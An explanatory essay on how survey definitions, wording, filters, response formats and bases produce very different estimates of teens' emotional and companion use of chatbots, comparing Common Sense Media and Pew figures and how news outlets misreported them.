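# How survey wording shapes estimates of emotional and companion use of chatbots

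## What counts as emotional or companion use, and how a survey turns it into a percentage

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use chatbots to look things up, write and do schoolwork. Some also tell them about a quarrel or a bad week, and a few come to treat one as a friend. Researchers study two overlapping kinds of use. Emotional use means using a chatbot to talk about feelings or personal problems, or to get comfort or mental health advice. Companion use means using one as a friend, partner or regular company, whatever its makers intended. Chatbots themselves fall roughly into two groups. Companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, are made for personal or role-play conversation. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, do many jobs, which can include keeping someone company.

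Estimates of prevalence, the share of a population that does a given thing in a given period, vary widely. In a spring 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, commissioned by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for young people, 72 percent said they had used AI companions at least once (Robb and Mann, 2025, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*). In a Pew Research Center survey of the same age group that autumn, 12 percent said they had used a chatbot to get emotional support or advice (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*).

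Both figures can be right. The 72 percent includes any teen who had ever interacted with an "AI companion", defined broadly enough to include ChatGPT when someone uses it as one. The 12 percent includes only teens who said yes to one particular purpose. Robb and Mann, whose survey produced the 72 percent figure, also asked teens how they used or viewed AI companions, and 12 percent of the whole sample chose emotional or mental health support.

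### Product, purpose and relationship

A researcher can define emotional or companion use by product, purpose or relationship. A definition by product counts everyone who has used a certain kind of app. Pew Research Center (2025) asked teens which chatbots they used and found that 9 percent of all teens used Character.AI. A definition by purpose counts people by what they wanted from the chatbot, as Pew's question about emotional support does. A definition by relationship counts people by what the chatbot is to them. In the Common Sense Media survey, 9 percent of teens said they used or viewed AI companions as a friend or best friend, while 46 percent saw them as a tool or program. Nothing suggests that the 9 percent who used Character.AI and the 9 percent who described AI companions as friends are similar groups.

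Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl has a fight with her mother and asks ChatGPT how to apologise and whether she is a bad daughter. A definition based on purpose counts her because she sought support. A definition based on product excludes her because she has never opened a companion app, and one based on relationship excludes her because she thinks of ChatGPT as a cleverer search engine.

Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, argues that researchers have too often described the machine when they meant to describe the relationship. An app's intended purpose does not determine how people use it. Banks instead defines machine companionship as a coordinated connection that a person values for its own sake, that unfolds over time and that feels positive. One long night of talking to a chatbot about a break-up would not qualify, however much it helped. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived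 AI Companionability* (2026) likewise separates companionship from what a person gets out of it, such as having emotional needs met. Surveys therefore need to count emotional use and companion use separately, even if many people do both.

A survey asking only about companion apps would have missed four in five of the companions named in Banks's sample of 467 adults in Britain and the United States, who all said they interacted with text-based AI for social purposes. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, reports that 74.9 percent named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion, 19.7 percent named a companion app, and the rest named chatbots inside social media platforms. Companion apps had this small a share even though Banks sought out their users. The first 400 recruits mostly talked about general-purpose chatbots, so Banks added 100 users of Character.AI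 and Replika and another 20 people from Reddit forums. Because the participants were recruited volunteers, these shares cannot be generalized to the public.

### From a question to a percentage

After researchers settle on a definition, they still have to make several choices, each of which can change the result. Pew's 12 percent is a convenient example because Pew publishes its questionnaire.

Respondents first need to know what a survey's terms cover. Common Sense Media showed teens a definition of AI companions several sentences long. Pew gave only examples, asking about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", and left teens to infer what else counted.

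A filter question then determines who gets the later questions. Pew used two filters. Teens first said how much they had heard about chatbots, and the 5 percent who had heard nothing skipped the questions about using them. The others said whether they ever used one, and only the 894 who answered yes saw the item on emotional support. Filters spare people questions that don't apply to them, but the final figure counts everyone screened out as a no. A teen who chats every evening with the assistant inside Snapchat, but doesn't think of it as a chatbot, would count as a non-user.

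The wording of the item can also change the percentage. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from 2005, in which 51 percent of respondents wanted it to be legal for doctors to give dying patients "the means to end their lives", but 44 percent did when the question described doctors helping such patients in "committing suicide". To test whether wording causes such a gap, researchers run a split-ballot experiment, giving random halves of one sample different versions of the question. Because the halves are otherwise alike, a significant difference in the answers comes from the wording. The 72 and 12 percent figures don't come from such an experiment. Two organisations asked different teens different questions about five months apart, so the comparison alone can't show how much of the gap comes from wording. The 2005 example also concerns an opinion, and wording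 may well affect reports of behaviour less. But reporting "emotional support" is partly a matter of opinion too, because a teen has to decide whether a conversation counted as that.

Response format also matters. People are more likely to give an answer when the survey offers it. After the 2008 US election, Pew Research Center found that 58 percent of voters picked the economy as their most important issue when it appeared on a list, against 35 percent who brought it up unprompted. *Does “Yes or No” on the Telephone Mean the Same…* (Smyth, Christian and Dillman, 2008) describes experiments in which people who had to answer yes or no to every item on a list endorsed significantly more items than people who ticked whatever applied. Pew made teens answer yes or no to each use of a chatbot, while Common Sense Media let them choose several answers to a single question. Other things being equal,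 Pew's format should produce the higher count, so it may be partly luck that both surveys arrived at 12 percent.

The reference period is the stretch of time a question covers. Pew asked about "ever", which counts a teen who tried it once two years ago the same as a teen who does it nightly. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 20.2 percent of respondents had used an AI companion at least once. Of those users, 31.1 percent had done so only once or twice, and 7.6 percent did so daily. Daily users were therefore about 1.5 percent of all respondents, so the same answers support a headline that one Briton in five has used an AI companion or that one in sixty-five uses one daily.

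That calculation depends on knowing the base, the group that a percentage is a percentage of. Among teens who use chatbots, 18 percent told Pew they had got emotional support or advice from one. Chatbot users make up 64 percent of all teens, so the share of all teens is

0.64 × 0.18 = 0.115, or about 12 percent.

Dividing 12 by 0.64 gives nearly 19 rather than 18 because Pew rounds its published figures. Rounding makes a difference of a point at most, but mistaking the 18 percent for a share of all teens would inflate the estimate by half, from 12 to 18 percent.

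Sometimes a survey report doesn't say which group a percentage describes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of the whole sample, 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. They also report that 5 percent used AI designed for companionship and 68 percent used general-purpose AI, but do not say of whom. If 68 percent of all participants had used general-purpose AI for these purposes, the 33 percent could not be right. The 68 percent could be a share of those who sought company or support, or it could be the share of all participants who use general-purpose AI for anything. Without knowing which, a reader cannot compare it with a figure from another survey.

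### Who answers

The polling company Ipsos reached the teens for Pew's survey through parents already on its probability panel, whose members are chosen at random. Ipsos now draws addresses from a US Postal Service list, invites the people who live there, and provides internet access to those who lack it. An opt-in panel takes volunteers, who typically sign up through advertisements or reward schemes. Some surveys combine the two, such as Common Sense Media's, which had 719 teens from a probability panel and 341 from an opt-in source.

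Volunteers who rush through surveys for the reward especially distort estimates of uncommon behaviour. In one opt-in poll, Pew Research Center found that 12 percent of adults under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, a significantly larger share than among older adults. The true share rounds to zero. Suppose that 4 percent of teens do something, and that 6 percent of a sample click yes to everything. The survey estimate will be almost 10 percent, more than double the true share. If the true share were 70 percent, the same careless respondents would raise the estimate only to about 72 percent. Regular companion use seems much closer to the 4 percent case.

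Random recruitment also has a weakness, because most people decline to take part. About 8 percent of the people Ipsos approached joined the panel, and 33 percent of those who joined were still active when the teen survey began. Of the panel members sampled for that survey, excluding those found to be ineligible, 45 percent completed it with their teen. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 1.2 percent. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that random sampling is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They have a commercial interest, since they work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both kinds of survey. But the low response rate lends their argument some support, because random sampling helps only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Probability panels still have a clear advantage in avoiding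 bogus answers. Pew Research Center (2026) describes polls with offline random recruitment as generally immune to them.

The last step is weighting, in which analysts count some respondents for more than one person and others for less until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, race and income. Pew recruited extra Black and Hispanic families so that it could report on those groups separately. Black teens were more likely than White teens to report getting emotional support from a chatbot (21 percent versus 8 percent), so without weights the extra Black respondents would have raised the national figure. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured. If lonely teens are less willing to fill in questionnaires, a sample perfectly balanced on age and income will still contain too few of them.

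### What the margin of error leaves out

Pew gives its teen survey a margin of error of plus or minus 3.3 percentage points. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, calls this the price of not talking to everyone. Pollsters usually calculate it so that, in 95 samples out of 100, the result falls within the margin of what a survey of the whole population would have found. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* say yes, the margin is

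1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters generally report that maximum. With 1,458 teens the formula gives 2.6 points. Pew's figure is 3.3 because uneven weights reduce precision, making this sample about as informative as a simple random sample of 880. For a share of 12 percent the margin shrinks to roughly 2 points, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 10 to 14 percent. Margins are larger for subgroups, and Pew reports 7.8 points for the 279 Black teens.

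Common Sense Media's margin of error was 4.2 points, though Robb and Mann acknowledge that statisticians have no agreed way to compute one when a sample includes volunteers. Even at the limits of both surveys' margins, the 72% and 12% figures are more than 50 points apart, so chance in the selection of teens did not produce the gap.

The margin of error does not include the effect of wording, because it describes only how much results would vary if the pollster asked the same question of another sample. A definition that raises the count by ten points raises it in every sample. Interviewing ten times as many teens would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated number. AAPOR therefore warns that a poll's overall margin of error cannot be measured. In *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, Kennedy (2024) calls the usual margin too small and cites an AAPOR review of 2020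 election polls in which 55 percent missed by more than their stated margin. One group of researchers has proposed doubling the usual margin. Pollsters can check election polls against the votes, but they have no count of the teens who confide in chatbots to check their surveys against.

The closest thing to an outside check on survey answers is telemetry, the records that a service, app or device makes automatically. Telemetry does not depend on memory, or on a teen's willingness to admit something embarrassing. But an analyst has to choose whether to count messages, conversations, users, or the weeks in which a user did something at least once, and these give different percentages. If 2 percent of conversations are emotional, they might come from a small group who talk of little else or from nearly every user now and then. Logs also do not record why someone wrote, so the analyst needs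 a classifier, usually another language model, to sort the conversations, and whoever writes its instructions has to decide what counts as emotional. Finally, a company's logs cover only people who use its product, a narrower group than all teens or all adults.

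## Common Sense Media's 2025 survey: 72 percent of teens have used AI companions

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,060 teens for the survey between April 30 and May 14, 2025. A third of the sample were opt-in volunteers whom the company Prodege recruited through emails, phone alerts and banners. The rest came from NORC's probability panel and answered the AI companion questions as part of a longer survey that NORC runs every quarter for several clients. NORC removed 11 interviews because the teen had skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the median time, or given the same answer throughout every grid. The cumulative response rate for the probability panel was 10.3 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for Pew's teen survey. The sample is respectable, so if the 72 percent figure is misleading, the likelier reason is how the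 teens understood the question.

### What the teens read

Robb and Mann gave respondents a definition of well over a hundred words. It describes AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", designed for conversations that feel personal, unlike regular assistants that mainly answer questions or do tasks. It gives four examples of what a teen can do with a companion: chat about the day, an interest or "anything on your mind"; talk through feelings or get another perspective on something tough; create a digital companion with a chosen personality; or role-play with characters from shows, games and books. The definition then names Character.AI and Replika, and says that using sites like ChatGPT or Claude "as companions" could count too. The last sentence excludes homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants "that just answer questions".

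The opening of the definition identifies companions by what a company designed the product to do, but the sentence about ChatGPT identifies them by how the teen uses it. That sentence doesn't explain what using ChatGPT as a companion involves, so a teen has to rely on the four examples. The first, chatting about interests, is very easy to meet. A boy who asks ChatGPT who will win the league and then argues with the answer for ten minutes has chatted about his interests, but it's unclear, even to him, whether he has used an AI companion.

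The exclusion at the end doesn't make the definition clear either, because many teens use ChatGPT as their homework helper, and the definition includes ChatGPT. An attentive reader can work out that whether ChatGPT counts depends on how it is used, but a thirteen-year-old in the middle of a long questionnaire may notice only the familiar name.

Robb and Mann then asked teens, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" rather than whether they had ever used one. The 72 percent is everyone who chose an answer other than "never." A frequency question assumes some contact and offers "never" as one choice among several, which probably makes it easier for an unsure teen to choose a low frequency than to answer yes to a yes-or-no question. "Interact with" is also broad enough to include sending a single message to a cartoon character. Robb and Mann didn't give half the sample a yes-or-no version,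 so the size of the question format's effect is unknown, and it may be small.

Eight percent of all teens said they interacted with AI companions several times a day, 5 percent once a day and 21 percent a few times a week. Adding those who did so a few times a month brings the total to 52 percent, the group Robb and Mann call regular users. Another 20 percent of teens had used AI companions less often, so more than a quarter of the teens counted in the 72 percent were occasional users, including any who had tried one only once.

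### From 72 percent to 4

The same survey also produced figures much smaller than 72 percent. Robb and Mann asked some questions of all 1,060 teens and others only of the 758 who had used a companion, so the table gives each result as a share of both groups. Dividing a share of all teens by 0.72 gives the share of users.

| What the teen reported | Share of all teens | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
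| Has ever interacted with an AI companion | 72% | 100% |
| Does so at least a few times a month | 52% | 72% |
| Does so daily | 13% | 18% |
| Uses or views them as a tool or program | 46% | 64% |
| Any social or relationship purpose | 33% | 46% |
| Conversation or social practice | 18% | 25% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% | 17% |
| Role-play or imaginative scenarios | 12% | 17% |
| A friend or best friend | 9% | 13% |
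| Romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% | 11% |
| Has chosen one over a person for a serious talk | 24% | 33% |
| Uses them partly to feel less lonely | 4% | 6% |
| Spends more time with them than with friends | 4% | 6% |

The rows from "tool or program" to "romantic or flirtatious" come from one question, which asked every teen to tick whatever described how they "use or view" AI companions. The rows' percentages of users are accurate only if no non-users ticked those boxes, which is doubtful because a teen who has never used Replika can still view it as a program.

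A third of teens answered that question with "none of these", although only 28 percent had never used a companion. Even if every non-user ticked it, at least 5 percent of teens had used companions and still chose "none of these" rather than "tool" or "other". The list had no option for fun or curiosity, the two most common reasons users gave when Robb and Mann asked why they used companions (30 and 28 percent). A teen who once chatted with a Character.AI character out of curiosity might well have ticked "none of these".

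If nobody ticked "none of these" together with another answer, 67 percent of teens ticked at least one description. The shares for social purposes (33 percent), the tool answer (46) and "other" (4) add up to 83 percent, so roughly 12 to 16 percent of teens must have both called companions a tool and named a social purpose. That leaves 30 to 34 percent of all teens who called them a tool and named no social purpose. Some of these teens may be non-users giving a view, and others may role-play daily without thinking of it as social. But if some teens did report ordinary ChatGPT use as companion use, most of those teens are probably in this group.

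Practising social skills came up in three separate questions, and the answers disagree:

- Asked why they used companions, with room for three reasons, 7 percent of users said it helped them practise social skills. That is 5 percent of all teens.
- Asked how they used or viewed companions, 18 percent of all teens ticked conversation or social practice.
- Asked which skills they had practised with a companion and then used in real life, 39 percent of users picked at least one, which is 28 percent of all teens.

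The same teens gave all these answers in one sitting, so differences in sampling or timing can't explain the spread from 5 to 28 percent. The questions differ in meaning, since teens can practise social skills with a companion without that being their reason for using it. Format must matter too. The question about real life assumed that teens had practised and listed concrete skills, such as apologising or starting a conversation, while the question about reasons allowed at most three answers and listed practice alongside other options such as entertainment.

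Robb and Mann report that 67 percent of teens found conversations with AI companions less satisfying than those with real-life friends, 21 percent about the same and 10 percent more satisfying. They give all 1,060 teens as the base, and only 2 percent left the question blank. Since 28 percent had never used a companion, roughly a quarter of the sample must have rated conversations they had never had. If the 31 percent who found AI at least as satisfying were all users, they would make up 43 percent of users.

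### Were they thinking of ChatGPT?

Robb and Mann raise the main doubt themselves in their limitations section, where they write that some respondents may have confused general AI use, such as ChatGPT for homework, with companion use, which would inflate the figures. Michael Robb, the head of research at Common Sense Media, told Education Week that the percentage was so high he wondered whether teens had mixed up companions with the language models underneath them (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*). Jacqueline Nesi, who studies teenagers and technology, thought the numbers might be slightly inflated if teens took the survey to cover any chatbot, according to Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. In her Techno Sapiens newsletter post *Are AI companions replacing real friends?*, Nesi wrote that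 the results "hinge almost entirely on the definition" and reprinted the definition in full.

The 72 percent figure may overstate companion use by more than a little. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that only 64 percent of the teens in Pew's survey used chatbots of any kind, and companion users can't outnumber chatbot users. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap, since the two surveys' combined margin of error is about 5 points. Some of the gap may come from Pew's wording, "Do you ever use", because a teen who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave up could fairly answer no. Still, for the 72 percent to count only companion use, practically every teen who uses a chatbot would have to use it as a companion.

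Common Sense Media's 2026 census counted chatbots and companions together and found that 77 percent of teens had used one in their free time, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). That is only 5 points above the 2025 survey's 72 percent, which was meant to exclude ordinary chatbot use. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the census asked about free time and came more than a year later, but they are close enough to also suggest that many teens in 2025 answered about AI chat in general.

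Robb replied to this doubt that, even with some inflation, "it's likely still a lot of kids using" companions. The smaller figures partly support him. Somebody who only does algebra with ChatGPT has little reason to tick "emotional or mental health support" or "a friend or best friend", so confusion over the definition should inflate those figures much less. About a third of teens named some social purpose, and about one in ten named each of the more intimate ones. The third could be too high, because its largest part is "conversation or social practice", which a teen rehearsing for a Spanish oral might tick. It could also be too low, because the list had no box for simply chatting, and Robb and Mann warn that teens may under-report behaviour they think others disapprove of. A few careless respondents could also account for a good part of an answer as rare as romance (8 percent), so I would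 not put much weight on the ranking of the last few items.

There is also a good case for counting ChatGPT. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes people forming companion-like relationships with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although the companies behind them call such use rare. Most of Banks's participants had formed such relationships too. Pew found that 59 percent of American teens used ChatGPT and 9 percent used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. If even a sixth of the teens who use ChatGPT confide in it, they outnumber all the teens on Character.AI. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) also applies the term "AI companion users" to adults who have used language models such as ChatGPT or Copilot for social, emotional and personal purposes.

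Including ChatGPT was therefore defensible, but the published results don't show which product a teen had in mind, and Robb and Mann leave that to future research. A follow-up asking what the teen last used and what they last talked about would have separated teens who confide in ChatGPT from those who use it to check their essays. Giving a random half of the sample the definition without its ChatGPT sentence would have shown how many percentage points that sentence added to the estimate.

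### How the claim changed in the retelling

Common Sense Media announced the results on July 16, 2025. In its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), it called the use of AI companions "mainstream teen behavior", and its chief executive, James Steyer, spoke of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". The survey hardly supports Steyer's remark, since 80 percent of users spent more time with their friends than with AI companions and only 6 percent spent less. Common Sense Media had already recommended that nobody under 18 use these products and was backing legislation to ban them for minors, so it stood to benefit from a striking number. But it worded the headline figure accurately, since 72 percent of the teens surveyed had used AI companions at least once.

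News outlets described the result more loosely. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* opened with the claim that 72 percent of teens "say they use AI for companionship". Teens had actually reported how often they interacted with something that fit the survey's definition of a companion, which they could do just for fun. Axios' wording treated using a type of product as evidence of a motive, but the survey's figures for similar motives are far lower: 9 percent for friendship and about 4 percent for feeling less lonely. Axios also had to correct its story, which first reported that more than half of these teens did so every day, when the true share was 18 percent. It did tell readers that the definition included ChatGPT and Claude.

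An NPR story on Michigan Public, *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), went further, with a headline implying that most teens had flirted with AI when 8 percent reported doing so. ScienceAlert captioned a picture "3 in 4 American Teens Are Forming Relationships With AI" and named only companion apps as places to form them. In Futurism, Harrison Dupré's *A Staggering Proportion of Teens Say Talking to AI Is Better* told readers that Common Sense Media had defined companions as distinct from a general-use chatbot like ChatGPT, which reverses one sentence of the definition. The "staggering proportion" in the headline was 10 percent, or 31 percent including teens who rated talking to AI and talking to people about equally. Harrison Dupré gives both numbers correctly later in the article.

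Other errors came from confusing the share of all teens with the share of teens who had used AI companions. The results contain three different figures of 33 percent: teens who named a social purpose, teens who ticked "none of these", and *users* who had taken something serious to an AI companion instead of a person. Klein, in Education Week, made the story milder by giving the social purposes as about a third of users, when they were a third of all teens and up to 46 percent of users. CBS News' *More teens say they're using AI for friendship* made the opposite error and reported that 33 percent of teens had discussed serious matters with AI instead of people, when the share of all teens was about 24 percent. Common Sense Media's press release correctly gave the figure as a share of users, but its web page for Robb and Mann's report says "a third of teens".

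Some later accounts also omit the ChatGPT sentence. Slides presenting Robb and Mann's results, made after November 2025, reproduce most of the definition, including the line about homework helpers, but leave out the product examples and the mention of ChatGPT and Claude. The next slide shows Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Meta's AI characters, so anyone who sees the 72 percent figure there will reasonably take it for the share of teens on companion apps. Sceptics can also rely too much on the line excluding homework helpers. In jasmi.news' *AI friends too cheap to meter*, the writer first thought the figure for regular users had to reflect ChatGPT use for homework. The writer dropped the idea because the survey explicitly excluded such uses, though some respondents may not have followed that instruction.

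Academic papers have cited the figure with varying care. *What Parents Can See* (2026) keeps the broad meaning and counts general-purpose assistants "used the same way". *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites the 72 percent to introduce a study of five apps sold specifically as companions, a much narrower category than the survey covered. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) cites it in the same sentence as Pew's 12 percent for emotional support, without mentioning that the two figures use different definitions. It also credits the 72 percent to Common Sense Media's 2026 survey instead of the 2025 one.

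## Pew's 12 percent and Common Sense Media's 37 percent: two questions about feelings

Pew's 12 percent looks easier to compare with a newer Common Sense Media figure than with the 72 percent, because the newer question, like Pew's, doesn't mention companions, and both surveys drew on probability panels. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and published the results that June as *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026). Among those who used AI, 37 percent had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Yet when both figures are expressed as shares of all teens, Common Sense Media's is about three times Pew's.

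### Pew's list of eight uses

Pew asked the 894 teens who had said they used chatbots, "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" They answered yes or no for each of eight uses, which Pew listed in random order for each teen so that position would not favor any use. McClain and colleagues found that 89 percent of users had searched for information and 85 percent had got help with schoolwork. The two least common uses were casual conversation, at 25 percent, and "Get emotional support or advice", at 18 percent. These equal 16 and 12 percent of all teens.

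In "emotional support or advice," the word "emotional" could describe only the support, or both the support and the advice. Under the first reading, a teen who once asked ChatGPT which phone to buy should answer yes. Most teens presumably took the second reading, because asking a chatbot for some kind of advice is so common that far more than 18 percent of users would have said yes under the first.

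Casual conversation is the item on Pew's list closest to companion use, but it covers both a teen who talks to the same character every night and one who typed "what's up" out of boredom. McClain and colleagues don't report how many teens said yes to both casual conversation and seeking support. The share who did at least one would be 16 percent if everyone who sought support also chatted casually, and 28 percent if nobody did both. Quoting the 12 percent as the share of teens who use chatbots in a personal way therefore leaves out between 4 and 16 percent of teens.

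### Putting both answers on one base

Common Sense Media first showed children a definition of AI that named five kinds: chatbots, AI summaries on search pages, image and video generators, learning tools and writing assistants. It then asked how often, if ever, they used or interacted with any type of AI. It asked the 86 percent who ever did "How often do you use AI for...?" about seven uses, with answers from "almost constantly" to "never". The 37 percent is everyone who chose an answer other than "never" for using AI to discuss their feelings or problems: 5 percent did so daily, 8 percent weekly, 10 percent monthly and 14 percent less than once a month.

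The 37 percent, like Pew's 18 percent, is a share of users. As a share of everyone it becomes

0.86 × 0.37 = 0.318, or about 32 percent of all children aged 9 to 17.

The same calculation works for each age group.

| Survey and age group | Uses the technology | Users who said yes | Share of everyone that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 13 to 17 (chatbots) | 64% | 18% | 12% |
| Census, 9 to 12 (any AI) | 81% | 29% | 23% |
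| Census, 13 to 15 (any AI) | 89% | 39% | 35% |
| Census, 16 to 17 (any AI) | 92% | 48% | 44% |

If each age has about the same number of children, the combined figure for the two older groups, ages 13 to 17, is 38 percent. That is 26 points above Pew's figure for the same ages. Even the 9- to 12-year-olds in the census were nearly twice as likely to report discussing their feelings with AI as Pew's teenagers were to report getting support from a chatbot. Sampling error, about 5 points either way on the 38 percent and 2 on the 12 percent, is too small to explain the gap.

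Regular use is much rarer. Eleven percent of all children (13 percent of AI users) discussed feelings with AI at least weekly, and about 4 percent of all children did so daily. Common Sense Media also asked every child whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems. Fifty-six percent chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend, 5 percent an AI chatbot, and 5 percent no one. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 2 percent of those who rated it 9 or 10.

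These figures don't conflict, because a girl who would rather talk to her mother may still message ChatGPT when her mother is asleep. The 5 percent is more relevant to concerns about chatbots replacing parents and friends, while the 32 percent is more relevant to whether a chatbot needs to handle a child's distress safely, since even a single conversation can go wrong.

### Why the census figure is three times as high

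The two surveys differed in what they asked about, how children could answer and when they took place. Both also asked about schoolwork and fun in almost the same words, which helps in judging these differences. Pew's items were "Get help with schoolwork" and "For fun or entertainment", and Common Sense Media's were "Help with schoolwork or homework" and "Entertainment or just for fun". Among all teens, 54 percent reported getting help with schoolwork in Pew's survey and about 83 percent in Common Sense Media's. For fun, the figures were 47 percent and about 78 percent.

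The surveys are roughly 30 points apart on schoolwork, where their items hardly differ, which is slightly more than the gap on feelings. We therefore can't credit the whole 26-point gap on feelings to the difference between "discussing" and "getting support". We also can't assume that whatever raised the homework figure raised the feelings figure by the same amount. The gap on feelings is much larger in proportion, since the census figure is three times Pew's for feelings and about one and a half times Pew's for schoolwork. Some of the differences between the surveys also matter more for homework than for feelings.

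#### All AI or only chatbots

The census, for example, covers every kind of AI. That brings in many more homework users, because search summaries and maths tutoring apps can help with homework, though hardly anyone uses a tool like Grammarly to discuss a break-up. A child might type "why do my friends ignore me" into Google, read the AI summary and count that as discussing a problem, but such cases are probably few.

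The census figures limit how large this effect could be. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 71 percent had used a chatbot and another 18 percent had used only other kinds of AI. Among 16- to 17-year-olds, the figures were 77 and 15 percent. (One chart in the census gives AI users as the base for the chatbot figures, but 823 of the 1,204 children had used a chatbot, so the base must be all children.) Even if all the teens who used only other kinds of AI had discussed feelings with a search summary or an image generator, which is very unlikely, excluding them would lower the figure for 13- to 17-year-olds from 38 to about 22 percent, still well above Pew's 12 percent.

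Pew's filter could also have lowered its figure. If the 36 percent of teens it screened out confided in some form of AI as often as chatbot users did, the true share would be 18 percent instead of 12. That assumption is generous, because these teens had just said they didn't use chatbots or had never heard of them.

#### "How often" or yes and no

On Pew's list, a teen who once complained to ChatGPT about a teacher has to decide whether that counts as a yes. On the scale in Common Sense Media's census, the same teen can choose the less committal "less than once a month". The census counted every answer except "never" as use, and "less than once a month" accounted for 14 of the 37 percentage points.

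If the scale had produced all of those answers, excluding them would leave 23 percent of AI users. Common Sense Media doesn't break down the frequencies by age for this item, but if teens' answers were distributed like those of all the children, about 24 percent of teens discussed their feelings with AI at least monthly. That is still twice Pew's figure, even though it leaves out rare users, whom Pew should have counted because it asked about "ever". The scale's lowest option could therefore account for up to about half of the gap. To account for more, the scale would have to lead teens to report monthly or weekly conversations that they would deny on a yes-or-no list. Experiments have compared such formats on other subjects, but neither organisation ran one here.

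By the same calculation, around 14 percent of teens discussed their feelings with AI at least weekly, which is close to Pew's 12 percent for "ever." Perhaps teens said yes to Pew only if getting support from a chatbot had become something of a habit. The similarity could also be a coincidence.

#### Discussing feelings or getting support

Common Sense Media asked about something the child did, and Pew asked about something the child received, so a child who found the conversation useless could truthfully answer yes to Common Sense Media and no to Pew. For example, a boy who is dropped from his football team might tell ChatGPT that he is furious, get a list of breathing exercises and close the app in disgust. He has discussed his feelings but hasn't got any support. Emotional use, as defined here, includes both. "Personal problems" is also a broad category, and being dropped from the team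 would qualify even if the boy only wanted to know how to get back on it.

The other items on each list may also have affected the figures. A child in the census who had asked about acne or university could report that under health or decisions about the future, leaving the feelings item for other troubles. Pew had no such items, so a teen who had asked a chatbot about something personal could choose only among information, casual conversation and emotional support. Having fewer options for personal topics should have raised Pew's figure, if anything.

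"Emotional support" may also sound needier than "discussing". If the phrase embarrassed boys more than girls, fewer boys than girls should have said yes to Pew, but McClain and colleagues report that boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same kinds of tasks. In the census, 37 percent of both boys and girls who used AI had discussed their feelings with it. The phrase could still have made boys and girls equally reluctant to say yes.

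The two questions also produce different patterns by race and ethnicity. In Pew's survey, Black teens were the most likely to say yes, at 21 percent, compared with 13 percent of Hispanic and 8 percent of White teens. Among AI users in the census, 45 percent of Hispanic, 37 percent of Black and 35 percent of White children had discussed their feelings. If the census question were just a broader version of Pew's, Black teens should stand out in both. The census had fewer than 200 Black children and included younger ages, so chance and age may explain part of the difference. Still, it suggests that the two questions measure somewhat different behaviour, or that teens from different backgrounds understand "support" differently.

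Nothing suggests that the census answers are mostly careless, and random clicking would not produce the patterns in them. Among AI users, 45 percent of those who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed their feelings with AI, against 31 percent of those who were hardly ever lonely. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings agreed that AI sometimes understood them better than most people did, compared with 3 percent of the AI users who hadn't. But many children who were hardly ever lonely had also discussed their feelings with AI, presumably about ordinary troubles, and three quarters of the children who had done so didn't agree that it understood them better.

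Common Sense Media blurred the distinction in its own commentary, which combined "discussing your feelings" and "practicing conversations or social skills" into "social and emotional support", a phrase close to Pew's wording. On the day of release, its *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) described AI as having become "a confidant" for some kids. Prothero (2026), in *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help*, wrote in Education Week that adolescents were regularly using AI for school and emotional support. "Regularly" fits schoolwork better than emotional support, because 48 percent of young AI users used AI for schoolwork at least weekly and 13 percent used it that often to discuss feelings.

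#### Five and a half months

Some of the gap may be real change, because teenagers took up chatbots quickly between the two surveys. Pew finished its interviews on October 9, 2025, and SSRS, the research firm that ran the census, began on March 18, 2026. About 73 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds in the census had used a chatbot, compared with 64 percent in Pew's survey, although the census's "have you ever used" is a little broader than Pew's "do you ever use".

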